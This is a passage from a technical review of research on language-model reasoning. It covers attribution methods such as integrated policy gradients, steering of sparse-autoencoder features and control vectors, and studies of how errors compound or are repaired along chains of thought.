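$$\mathrm{IPG}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{t,i} \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\Bigl[A_t\, \frac{\partial}{\partial h_{t,i}} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t; \alpha h_t)\Bigr]\, d\alpha$$

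A component that stays at zero gets no credit. The path scales every component in the layer together, so each score is one component's share of their joint effect. That share can differ from the effect of removing the component alone.

### One feature in the two-method example

Suppose the feature from the earlier example, which adds 1 to the logit of method A, has an activation of 1. Methods A and B succeed 90% and 30% of the time. If we scale the activation to a fraction $\alpha$ of its value, the policy gradient is $0.6\,\pi_A(1-\pi_A)$, where $\pi_A$ is the probability of method A at that setting.

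| Fraction of the activation | Probability of method A | Success rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.356 | 0.513 | 0.137 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.586 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.660 | 0.144 |

The integral of the slope from 0 to 1 is 0.147, which is exactly how much the feature raises the success rate. The average of the slopes at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 is also 0.147.

### The procedure

To find the components, Li and colleagues do the following:

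1. For each question, sample a group of three or five responses and score each one.
2. Turn the scores into group-relative advantages, as GRPO does, and give every token in a response the same advantage.
3. Scale the activations at one layer to ten evenly spaced fractions of their actual values. At each setting, calculate how the log-probability of each token changes with each component, and weight the result by the advantage.
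4. Average the ten results, multiply by the actual activation and add up over the tokens.
5. Average each component's scores over the questions and pick the components with the highest averages.

They then multiply the chosen components by a constant, such as 1.1, at every step while the model writes a new answer. Setting them to zero instead tests whether the model needs them. Finding the components in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model took two hours on one graphics processor. It also required few questions, since amplifying neurons chosen from 50 gave the same accuracy on grade-school mathematics (83.5%) as amplifying neurons chosen from 500.

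The scores in the first step can come from a right-or-wrong rule or from a reward model, a separate network that rates the quality of a response.

### Do the scores add up to the change in outcome?

Li and colleagues state that all the component scores add up to the difference in expected outcome between the original model and the model with its activations set to the baseline. Their proof is sound if the rollouts at each point on the path come from the model with its activations scaled to that point. However, the formula that defines the scores and the version they use with GRPO both use rollouts from the original model.

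The difference can be large. If all the rollouts come from the original model, the scores add up to an advantage-weighted change in the log-probability of text it has already written. In the two-method example, this gives the feature a score of 0.144, close to the true 0.147. But suppose the feature adds 4 to the logit instead of 1, and method A still has a probability of 0.6 when the feature is active. Removing the feature would then lower the success rate by 34 percentage points, but its score would be 0.576, or 58 points. The score grows in proportion to the amount the feature adds to the logit, while the success rate can't fall below 30%. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group, as GRPO does, would roughly double the score again.

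The ten-step sum may also miss much of the loss of information near the baseline. Qwen and Llama models rescale the hidden state before each attention or feedforward block, so shrinking the state to a tenth of its full size barely changes the next block's input. Much of the information may disappear only between 0.1 and 0 of full size, and the sum has no point inside that interval.

These problems matter less because Li and colleagues use the scores only to rank components. But a score of 0.05 doesn't mean that a component contributes five percentage points of accuracy.

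The Alignment Forum post *circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy* proposes a similar combination of policy gradients and integrated gradients, but its method samples new chains from the altered model at every point on the path. The proof requires this, although it means generating a separate set of rollouts for each point. The author had not implemented the method, partly because fast generation software can't easily run a model with its activations set between two values.

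### Is influence through the cache counted?

As printed, each term in IPG links a hidden state only to the token drawn at the same step. This covers influence through the text, because the advantage reflects what happens after that token. But the same hidden state also feeds the keys and values that later tokens read. The full gradient for a state at step $t$ would be

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h_{t,i}} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{u \ge t} A_u\, \frac{\partial}{\partial h_{t,i}} \log \pi_\theta(a_u \mid s_u; h_{1:u})\Bigr]$$

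The printed formula keeps only the term with $u = t$ and omits the terms with $u > t$, which carry the influence through the cache. If a component stores an intermediate result that doesn't affect the next token but helps the model 200 tokens later, the printed formula assigns it no credit.

The program may still include these terms. If it runs the whole response through the model, adds up the weighted log-probabilities and backpropagates once, automatic differentiation follows the attention links to earlier positions and includes the influence through the cache. If it processes one token at a time and treats the stored keys and values as constants, it leaves that influence out. Li and colleagues promised to release their code once a venue accepted the paper. The lines that request the gradient and those that store or detach the cache would show which method they used. Someone with the code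 could also take the gradient of one late token's log-probability with respect to a much earlier state and check whether that gradient enters the score.

The experiments that amplify or ablate components include both routes. A ranking that ignored the cache could still pick useful components, but it would tend to miss those that work mainly by storing information for later tokens.

### What happens when the chosen components are removed?

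When Li and colleagues set the top-ranked sparse autoencoder features in the Qwen model to zero, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 63.0% to 28.8%. Setting a random selection of features to zero lowered it only to 59.8%. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows general instructions, the score fell from 12.1 to 10.8 without the top-ranked features and to 9.8 without the random ones. The top-ranked features therefore matter much more than the random ones for mathematics, but not for following general instructions.

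The random control may be too weak. At each token, the autoencoder keeps only 32 of its 24,576 features active, so features drawn uniformly at random would usually be zero already, and ablating them would change nothing. IPG tends to select active features because it multiplies by the activation. A fairer control would ablate other features that are equally active in mathematical text. General damage to the model could also show up more clearly in mathematics than in AlpacaEval, since one wrong digit can ruin a long calculation but a clumsy sentence does little harm to an essay. Still, these objections probably can't explain the whole difference between a loss of 34 points and a loss of 3.

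Li and colleagues also compared IPG with a direct ablation test. They ablated random groups of neurons and made a reference list from the groups that lowered accuracy most when ablated. The list held 77 neurons, about 5% of the layer. On average, 30.5% of IPG's top neurons were on the list, compared with 9.1% for integrated gradients and 6.4% for a random choice. In a DeepSeek model of the same size, whose chains averaged about 4,000 tokens, the figures were 24.6%, 6.6% and 6.4%. Even a perfect method might not reach 100%, because a neuron can get onto the list due to the others in its group. These results are good evidence that IPG's ranking reflects the effect of ablation on the outcome, including in long chains.

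### How much does amplifying them help?

Amplification had much smaller effects. The table shows the Qwen model's accuracy in percent. AIME is a competition with 30 questions, and GPQA is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Benchmark | Original | Random neurons | Most active neurons | Integrated gradients | IPG neurons | IPG features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.41 | 82.86 | 82.56 | 82.94 | 84.61 | 84.76 |
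| MATH-500 | 63.00 | 63.20 | 63.40 | 64.40 | 65.80 | 66.00 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.00 | 16.67 | 20.00 | 13.33 | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| GPQA | 24.75 | 26.77 | 25.75 | 29.29 | 33.33 | 35.35 |

The ten-point gain on AIME amounts to three of the 30 questions. Amplifying random neurons gained two questions, and amplifying the most active neurons gained three. Li and colleagues give 95% intervals of less than five points either way for AIME, but with 30 questions, the interval for a score of 20% should be about 14 points either way. Their intervals probably leave out the uncertainty from having so few questions.

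The gain on GPQA is larger, at 17 to 21 questions. But the original model did no better than guessing among the four options for each question. Amplification might have helped it reason about science, or just finish its answers in a form that the scoring program could read.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the IPG features scored highest on all four benchmarks, but the IPG neurons did not always beat the other neurons tested. They scored 27.3% on GPQA, slightly below the 27.8% for random neurons, and 42.4% on MATH-500, below the 43.0% for the most active neurons. An appendix shows that a larger model, Qwen3-14B, gained between 2.4 and 7.1 points on three benchmarks, but it includes no random control.

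Amplification also seems to be a poor test of whether a method has found the right components. Li and colleagues replaced the zero baseline with random noise. Weakening the neurons selected this way left the Qwen model at 78% on GSM8K, whereas weakening those selected with a zero or average baseline cut its accuracy to 21% or less. So the neurons selected with the noise baseline were mostly the wrong ones. Yet amplifying them gave 84.0%, close to the 84.6% from amplifying those selected with the zero baseline.

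### Do the same components help on other tasks?

Neurons that Li and colleagues found on MATH-500 raised accuracy on GSM8K to 84.1%, nearly as high as neurons found on GSM8K itself did. The same neurons raised the score on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, from 11.6% to 21.3%, while other selection methods reached at most 15.2%. On five-option commonsense questions, where guessing would score 20%, neurons found on HumanEval raised accuracy only from 21.1% to 22.7%.

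The method also picks many of the same neurons on different benchmarks. The overlap between two sets was 0.50 to 0.69, where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.08 to 0.14 for random sets. Using the neurons picked in the Qwen model also raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a DeepSeek model trained from the same base, from 60.6% to 63.8%.

This suggests that the neurons do something general. It could be a skill such as planning a solution, or a simpler habit such as continuing until the answer is complete.

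### What explains IPG's advantage?

Li and colleagues attribute IPG's advantage over ordinary methods to sequential influence, meaning a component's effect on many steps that together lead to the outcome. Their comparison can't isolate this. They gave integrated gradients and the other ordinary methods a different target, the log-probability of the answer tokens in a fixed response. IPG used every token in the response, plus information about which responses had scored well. Its lead could come from the extra tokens, the contrast between good and bad responses, the reward model's ratings, or the accumulation of effects. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the targets differ.

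A better comparison would run IPG on the same responses with their advantages shuffled at random, which would remove the information about the outcome but keep everything else. Restricting IPG to a single stretch of each chain would show how much it gains from summing over all the steps.

The source of the scores seems to matter a lot. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 65.8% with the reward model and 64.2% with the right-or-wrong rule. On GPQA, it fell from 35.35% to 26.77%, the same as for random neurons. The settings may differ, because this comparison used layer 24, while the main results give the best configuration for each method. It also isn't clear whether Li and colleagues amplified neurons or features here, because the accuracies with the reward model match the main results for neurons on three benchmarks but for features on GPQA. Even so, there is little evidence that correctness alone is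 enough to find components that help on GPQA.

Small groups probably make the right-or-wrong rule less useful. If the model solves a question 90% of the time, all three responses in a group are right 73% of the time, which makes every advantage zero. A reward model gives different ratings even to responses that are all correct, so every group produces some signal. But these ratings may partly reflect clear writing or a familiar format, in which case the components that IPG finds would partly contribute to those qualities.

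IPG also inherits GRPO's method of giving every token in a response equal credit, so it can't show which step of a chain was responsible for the outcome, even if each component's total credit is correct over many rollouts.

Li and colleagues track when their features are active, and find that some are active mainly near the beginning of a solution and others near the end. This shows when a feature responds to the text, but a feature can be active for a hundred tokens and change the outcome at only one of them. The Alignment Forum post suggests giving each component a separate score for each time step, which would address this problem, although the scores would be much noisier.

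### Choosing features by the words around them

Other researchers look for reasoning features without measuring outcomes. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, started from words that models use when they seem to be thinking something over, such as "wait" and "but". They compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with reference solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that were much more common in the reasoning. They then scored each feature in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

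$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\, H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is the average activation of feature $i$ from two tokens before one of the words to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ is its average everywhere else. The factor $H_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and is low for features that respond to only one or two of the words.

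Galichin and colleagues took the 200 highest-scoring features out of 65,536, read examples of text that activated them, and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They amplified each of these in turn. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by at least half a point for nine features and fell by more than two points for eight. They ran further tests on those nine and on one feature that shortened the reasoning. The best result was on AIME, where accuracy rose from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four questions. Half a point on MATH-500 is only two or three questions, so some of the nine features could have been selected by luck. Galichin and colleagues compared the amplified runs only with unedited runs, not with runs that amplified random features.

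Most of the amplified features also made the reasoning longer, in one case by 20.5% on MATH-500. The added length may be how they help. A model that writes "wait" more often has more chances to find a mistake, even if the feature represents only that word.

Galichin and colleagues also checked when the features appear during training. An autoencoder trained on the base model with ordinary text contained none of the 46. After they trained autoencoders further on both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 51% to 60% of the features appeared. They take this as evidence that the features are part of the model's reasoning process. But the reasoning model also writes "wait" and "but" far more often, so features that only detect those words would probably appear at the same stage.

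### Control vectors

A control vector is a direction that researchers add to the hidden state to change a model's behaviour. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025), in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, built such vectors from pairs of prompts, one that represents good reasoning and one that doesn't. In the simplest version, the vector at layer $\ell$ is the average difference between their hidden states at the final token:

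$$c_\ell = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl[H_\ell(P_k^+) - H_\ell(P_k^-)\bigr]$$

For their reported results, they used the direction in which these differences vary most.

Examples of good reasoning are easy to find because the model solves many problems correctly, but bad reasoning is harder to define. Højer and colleagues considered asking the model for a wrong answer, but a model that gives one on request may be reasoning well. They also tried using the model's actual mistakes, some of which were reasonable answers that the test didn't expect. They also used strings of 75 random characters. The resulting direction separates successful reasoning from gibberish, so it could represent coherent English, or text about the task, as easily as reasoning.

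Højer and colleagues improved Mistral-7B's accuracy on deductive puzzles and on GSM8K by adding a vector at the middle layer. A vector derived from the puzzles improved accuracy on GSM8K almost exactly as much as one derived from GSM8K. They take this as a sign that the vector captures something general about solving problems. But accuracy on GSM8K rose and fell irregularly as they changed the vector's strength, so the best setting may be partly due to chance. When Li and colleagues tested control vectors on the Qwen model, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 63.0% to 62.6%.

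A control vector adds the same direction whatever the model is doing. Even when it works, it doesn't show which components produced the answer in an ordinary run.

### Are these really reasoning features?

Features that are active in reasoning text may detect only its style. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this possibility in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text, then inserted a few of the tokens most associated with each feature into the web text. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, counting weak responses. In the combination with 45%, 23% of the features responded strongly.

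Ma and colleagues used another model, Gemini 3 Pro, to examine 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, they had the model describe what the feature might detect, write text without reasoning that should activate it, and paraphrase real reasoning so that it would not activate. This produced such counterexamples for every feature. Many features responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or "We are given".

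Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Training penalizes a sparse autoencoder for every feature it uses, so it tends to keep one large, stable signal and drop many small ones. Suppose a hidden state contains a verbal cue of size 1 in one direction, and a reasoning component of size 1 that spreads over 100 directions and varies from case to case. The reasoning component has a typical size of only 0.1 in each direction. If the penalty removes 0.3 from every coefficient and sets smaller ones to zero, the cue keeps a size of 0.7, while less than 0.3% of the reasoning component's energy (the sum of its squared coefficients) remains. The calculation assumes that reasoning does spread out in this way, and Ma and colleagues offer it as motivation, not as a proof about trained autoencoders.

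Under their strict standard, a genuine reasoning feature must respond to all kinds of reasoning, however it is paraphrased, and never to imitations of it. They point out that reasoning could instead be distributed over many features, none of which would meet this standard alone. We also don't know whether a feature for a simpler concept would pass if a capable model had ten rounds to look for counterexamples.

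IPG chooses features by their link to the outcome, so this criticism doesn't apply to its selection method. But the features it finds also look rather like phrase detectors. One is most active at "first step" in "Let's start with the first step", and another at "the answer" in "Therefore, the answer is 14". Such a feature can still affect the outcome. If it makes the model set out a solution in steps, the model writes down intermediate results that it can use later, and this raises accuracy. In Ma and colleagues' own steering test, amplifying the feature that best separated reasoning from web text reduced accuracy on GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6%, which shows that features of this kind can have large effects. A phrase detector may therefore deserve credit for an outcome, even if "reasoning feature" is the wrong name for it.

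### What does an intervention allow us to claim?

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about model internals using a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each level needs stronger evidence than the one before:

| Level | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Is the feature more active when the model reasons? | Galichin and colleagues' ReasonScore |
| Intervention | Does accuracy change if we ablate the feature? | Li and colleagues' test on MATH-500 |
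| Counterfactual | Would this particular answer have been different? | Rerunning one problem with the feature edited |

Galichin and colleagues' amplification tests and Li and colleagues' ablations are both interventions, so they support claims about accuracy on the tested problems. They don't show that the edited features are the only ones that matter, since another set might have the same effect.

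Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a language model, at least when the claim concerns a specific edit. In their main tests, Li and colleagues had the model pick its most probable token at every step, so a rerun with those settings involves no chance. In one problem, a lemon tree costs \$90 to plant and earns \$7.50 a year, and the question is how many years will pass before it starts to make money. The original model answered 12, when the owner has only broken even. With IPG's components amplified, it answered 13, which is right. The edit clearly changed this answer, but we can't tell from the rerun whether it improved the model's logic or just happened to push it towards different wording.

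Associations can be poor guides to the effects of interventions. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared the features active when a model answers directly with those active when it answers after a chain of thought. They ablated the shared features and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Cases with above-average overlap had an above-average drop 54% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected if the two were unrelated.

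Wang and colleagues used stricter controls than most studies in this area. Ablating the same number of other active features had almost no effect, even when they matched the size of the change to the hidden state. But ablating the most active features had a slightly larger effect than ablating the shared ones, so activity may explain much of a feature's importance. Li and colleagues' ablation test had no activity-matched control, so it can't rule out this explanation. Wang and colleagues edited only the position just before the answer, so their test doesn't measure what the features did earlier in the chain.

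Controls can also change how a positive result is interpreted. In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) looked for features that were active when Gemma-2-9B solved a problem in English but not when it failed the same problem in another language. Amplifying these features raised accuracy on competition mathematics in Korean from 49.2% to 52.4%, while amplifying random features lowered it to 46.8%. In Vietnamese, the chosen features raised accuracy from 48.2% to 51.8%, but random features raised it to 52.3%. Suppressing the chosen features in English lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.8 points, compared with 1.4 to 1.8 for random features. The chosen features therefore consistently had a larger effect than random ones when suppressed, but whether amplifying them helped more depended on the language.

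None of these experiments tests accumulation directly. Li and colleagues edit their components at every step, so a loss of 34 points could come from hundreds of small effects or from a few decisive tokens. They could distinguish the two by ablating the same features in only one tenth of each chain at a time. If one tenth accounted for most of the loss, the effect would depend on a particular stage of the solution. There would be evidence of accumulation if each tenth had a small effect and the loss grew steadily as more tenths were ablated.

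## Do small effects and errors grow, fade or get corrected along a chain?

Whether small effects build up depends on what happens later in the chain. For example, a wrong digit can spoil every line after it unless the model notices and fixes it. Some researchers argue that errors must multiply in long chains, while others find that reasoning models recover from almost any disturbance. The simplest argument for growth is a short calculation that leaves out repair, and including repair completely changes the result.

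### Compounding with and without repair

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability 1%, independently of the others, and the model never repairs a mistake. Then 100 steps all succeed with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, take the assumptions behind this argument from a 2023 talk by the computer scientist Yann LeCun. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the number of steps that a model can complete with an overall success rate $s$ is

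$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A chain then has an even chance of success at 69 steps when $p$ is 99% and at 693 steps when $p$ is 99.9%. Small gains in accuracy per step therefore allow much longer chains.

Now suppose that a chain that has gone wrong also has a 5% chance of recovering at each step. If $p_t$ is the probability that the chain is on track after $t$ steps, then

$$p_{t+1} = 0.99\,p_t + 0.05\,(1 - p_t), \qquad p_t = \tfrac{5}{6} + \tfrac{1}{6}\,(0.94)^t$$

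| Steps | On track without repair | On track with repair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 92% |
| 50 | 61% | 84% |
| 100 | 37% | 83% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 83% |

The success rate settles at about 83% because errors and recoveries balance at that level. Even a 0.1% chance of recovery would hold the long-run rate at 9%. Without any recovery, the rate would fall towards zero as long as errors kept happening. Varying the error rate from step to step would only change how fast it fell.

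Repair also makes early errors matter less than late ones. In this model, an error's effect on the chance of final success shrinks by 6% with each step that remains after it. An error with ten steps left lowers that chance by 54 percentage points, while one with 50 steps left lowers it by fewer than five.

Both versions are consistent with the rule that a model's own choices have an average advantage of zero. Without repair, a 100-step chain starts with a value of 0.37, which already accounts for the expected errors. Each correct step raises the value slightly, and an error drops it to zero.

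### A theorem about collapse

A theorem from February 2026 appears to show that long chains must fail. Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, considers how well an ideal observer could tell from a model's state whether the conclusion is the correct one. This "decision advantage" $\rho$ is 1 if the observer is always right and 0 if the observer can only guess. The theorem states that

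$$\rho(L) \le \rho_0\, e^{-\gamma L}, \qquad L^* = \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{\rho_0}{\tau}$$

where $L$ is the number of steps and $L^*$ is the length at which the bound falls to a chosen threshold $\tau$. With a decay of 5% per step, a starting advantage of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1, the limit would be 31 steps.

The proof assumes a contraction, meaning that each step makes the states that lead to right and wrong conclusions harder to tell apart by at least a fixed fraction. Exponential decay follows almost immediately from this assumption, which Liao says the paper does not derive from how transformers work.

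The assumption is also hard to reconcile with how a transformer generates text. Each step adds a token and removes nothing, so the longer text always contains the shorter one. Two sets of partial chains that an observer can distinguish now will therefore be at least as easy to distinguish later. If the state is the whole text, no contraction is possible until the text exceeds the model's context. The assumption might hold for a narrower state, such as a rolling cache that discards old entries.

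Contraction doesn't imply failure either. The repair model above satisfies the assumption, since each step makes chains that started on track 6% harder to tell apart from chains that started off track. Yet 83% of its chains are on track at any length. The effect of how a chain began fades, and if it began with an error, we would call that recovery.

Liao's experiments don't measure the contraction in a language model. One uses an artificial task in which a single wrong action means failure, and another simulates a walk along a line with random backward steps. In the third, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o explore a text adventure called TextWorld, where periodic resets and a rule against repeated moves helped them visit more places. However, the program stored and reused each model's choice for a given room and set of actions, so an agent that returned to the same situation repeated its move. This probably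 caused much of the looping that the resets stopped.

### Do errors lead to more errors?

The simple calculation also assumes that an error does not change the chance of the next one. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without using a chain of thought. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

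Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, length alone had almost no effect on accuracy, but earlier errors still lowered it. One plausible reason is that language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

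Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, but the software had removed their reasoning from earlier turns and left only the answers. Reinforcement learning may have made these models less inclined to imitate their history, or there may have been too little history to imitate. Models that did not reason also improved when Sinha and colleagues showed them only the last few turns, so the missing history probably explains part of the result. Within a single long chain, by contrast, a mistaken line stays in the model's context.

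Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested reasoning models with complete wrong solutions in view. They placed one or two failed drafts in the prompt, told the model to check each draft, and asked for a new solution. These are the success rates on 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics tournament:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% |
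| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% |

The open models typically lost 10 to 20 points on mathematics, and the strongest closed models lost much less. Telling a model that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. Cheng and colleagues also used the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They drew each solution as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after seeing the wrong draft were closer to it than solutions written without it, so the models had picked up some of the draft's structure as well as its numbers.

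Recognising the error helped some models more than others. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the responses that had correctly rejected the draft, two Nemotron models did about as well as they had without a draft, or better. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it had without a draft, even though this selection favours runs that were going well.

The drafts were in the prompt, but in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect inside the chain. They cut chains off after a failed approach and had the model continue eight times. Accuracy rose significantly when they deleted the failed branch before the model continued. Replacing the branch with a short summary also helped, but less. A model can therefore abandon an idea in its text and still be influenced by it later. Deleting the branch removes both its words and its stored keys and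 values, so the experiment doesn't show which of them carried the influence.

### Disturbing a chain part-way

An earlier influence can persist along a chain without changing the answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) measures how often disturbing a chain does change it. The researchers took correct chains from nine open reasoning models and disturbed each at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. Some disturbances were plausible but wrong steps or false facts. Others were random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia or the start of an unrelated chain of thought. Each model then continued each of its own disturbed chains eight times. All but the smallest model usually reached the right answer in at least five of the eight continuations on nearly every problem.

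In one test, von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning after each. The table shows accuracy on logic problems:

| Model | One wrong step | Three wrong steps | Five wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 48.4% | 45.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 89.4% | 84.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 96.9% | 94.7% |
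| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.1% |

The damage from wrong steps adds up, but each new one doesn't add more than the last. In the 32-billion-parameter R1 model, each additional wrong step lowered performance by about one point. In the smallest model, the second wrong step lowered it by 11 points and the fifth by less than two.

Early disturbances generally did more harm than late ones, but the simple repair model predicts the opposite. It assumes a fixed number of remaining steps, whereas a language model can add steps after a late disturbance. A chain that is 90% complete also contains most of a correct solution, which the language model can return to. There were exceptions, such as QwQ-32B on mathematics problems disturbed with Wikipedia text, where its score fell from 85% for the earliest disturbance to 77% for the latest.

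Recovery takes extra tokens. Inserting a wrong step lengthened the chain by 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models, and inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened it by 53% to 665%. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much even after a correct step was inserted, so its figures are a poor measure of how many extra tokens errors cause.

Models often recovered by expressing doubt, with phrases such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". In undisturbed chains, about 15% of sentences expressed doubt. This share rose sharply after a disturbance and returned to normal within about five sentences. When another model paraphrased the reasoning so far, the share fell to about 8% and accuracy dropped more consistently than after any other change, even though the paraphrase nearly always kept the meaning. The loss of doubt may explain the drop in accuracy, but paraphrasing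 changes the style in many other ways.

Adding the word "Wait" is a cleaner test. It raised the measured recovery rate by 7 to 21 points when it followed the start of an unrelated chain, but by less than one point when it followed a wrong step. The models already recovered from most wrong steps, so there was little room for improvement.

These tests probably overstate how well models recover in ordinary use. All nine models had already solved every problem, and a different model wrote the wrong steps. A model may reject another model's mistake on an easy problem more readily than its own mistake on a hard one.

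### Steps that the earlier reasoning does not support

*ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) is a system that looks for mistakes a model makes by itself. It is based on the idea that we can judge a step only against what the earlier steps have established. A language model first labels each step as one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, checking something or rejecting it. An ordinary program then applies the operation to a tree of established results and open hypotheses. The program also calculates whether the step follows and whether a correct solution is still reachable from that branch.

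In one logic puzzle, Qwen3-8B split the problem into two cases at step 66 and abandoned the second at step 86, although that case could still have led to the solution. At step 90 it derived a result that contradicted the first case's assumption. A standard scoring model that rates steps one at a time missed this contradiction and instead flagged step 112, where Qwen3-8B correctly gave up the first case.

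Human reviewers confirmed 78% of the unsupported steps that ARBOR flagged, compared with 9% for the scoring model. Li, Wang and colleagues then used odds ratios to compare how strongly different failures are linked to wrong answers. A ratio above 1 means that chains with the failure end in a wrong answer more often than other chains of the same length on the same task.

| Failure | Typical share of the chain spent on its consequences | Odds ratio for a wrong answer |
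|---|---|---|
| Deriving a result that doesn't follow | 2.6% | 2.90 |
| Wrongly rejecting a workable hypothesis | 37.5% | 0.87 |
| Abandoning a workable hypothesis | 20.8% | 1.07 |
| Deriving the same result again | 0.3% | 0.98 |

Some failures thus mainly waste tokens, because the model usually finds another way to the answer. Results that don't follow are more dangerous, because the model's own checks caught fewer than a third of them on each of the three tasks, and they contributed to most wrong answers but few right ones. The odds ratios may partly reflect difficulty, since harder puzzles probably produce both more bad steps and more wrong answers. A model's checks also aren't very independent of its earlier judgement. When Qwen3-8B rechecked a result, it changed its verdict less than 5% of the time.

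These findings weaken the optimistic version of the repair model, in which every error has the same chance of being repaired at each step, so all are eventually repaired. If a language model instead catches a third of its errors immediately and never catches the rest, then with a 1% error rate per step, 51% of chains are still on track after 100 steps but only 3.5% after 500. The share again falls towards zero, as it does without repair, but more slowly. Real chains should do better, because an unsupported step doesn't always affect the answer.

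ARBOR's counts come from one family of models and from puzzles in which a program can check every step. Li, Wang and colleagues note that ARBOR does not cover open-ended reasoning or mathematical proof, because nobody has defined the state the program would have to track.

### Can hidden states reveal that a chain has gone wrong?

If a model's hidden states contain signs of an error that its written checks miss, a probe could detect the error while the chain is still in progress. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to produce two scores after every sentence. The step-level score estimates whether the newest sentence introduces something wrong or unsupported, and the prefix-level score estimates whether the reasoning so far rests on such errors. The two scores can differ because a new step that is correct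 in itself may build on an earlier mistake.

Claude 4.5 labeled thousands of chains from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The step-level probe scored a faulty sentence higher than a sound one 87% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. For one model, this figure fell from about 89% in the first third of the chain to 82% in the last third. Later sentences follow a long and possibly faulty context, which makes a new error harder to detect.

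Lu and colleagues report that the prefix-level score rises quickly after an error but falls only after several correct steps. This would fit the evidence that rejected ideas keep their influence, but it rests mainly on a few example chains, and the method favours this pattern. During training, they penalised the prefix-level score for being lower than the step-level score but never for being higher, so nothing in that penalty pulls it back down when the step-level score falls. They also filtered out chains with implausible changes of state, such as a sudden return to correct reasoning. The slow recovery could therefore come from the detector as much as from the model.

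### Is influence concentrated or spread out?

Studies of influence seem to disagree much as studies of errors do. Chang found that 5% of the pieces of a chain carried about a quarter of the influence, and Bogdan and colleagues found planning sentences that sharply changed the likely answer. But Macar and colleagues describe a hint's influence as spread thinly over many sentences.

The three studies measure different things. Chang measured how much predictions at a few chosen points depend on earlier text. Bogdan and colleagues measured how far one sentence shifts the distribution of answers. Macar and colleagues studied a hint that stays in the prompt and can bias the whole series of choices.

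The formula for advantages shows how these quantities are related. Let $A_0(s_t, a)$ be the advantage of a step in a prompt without the hint. Along any chain, these advantages add up to $R - V_0(s_0)$. Averaging over chains that the model writes with the hint, where $\pi_h$ gives its probabilities, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_h[R] - V_0(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_h\Bigl[\sum_t \sum_a \pi_h(a \mid s_t)\, A_0(s_t, a)\Bigr]$$

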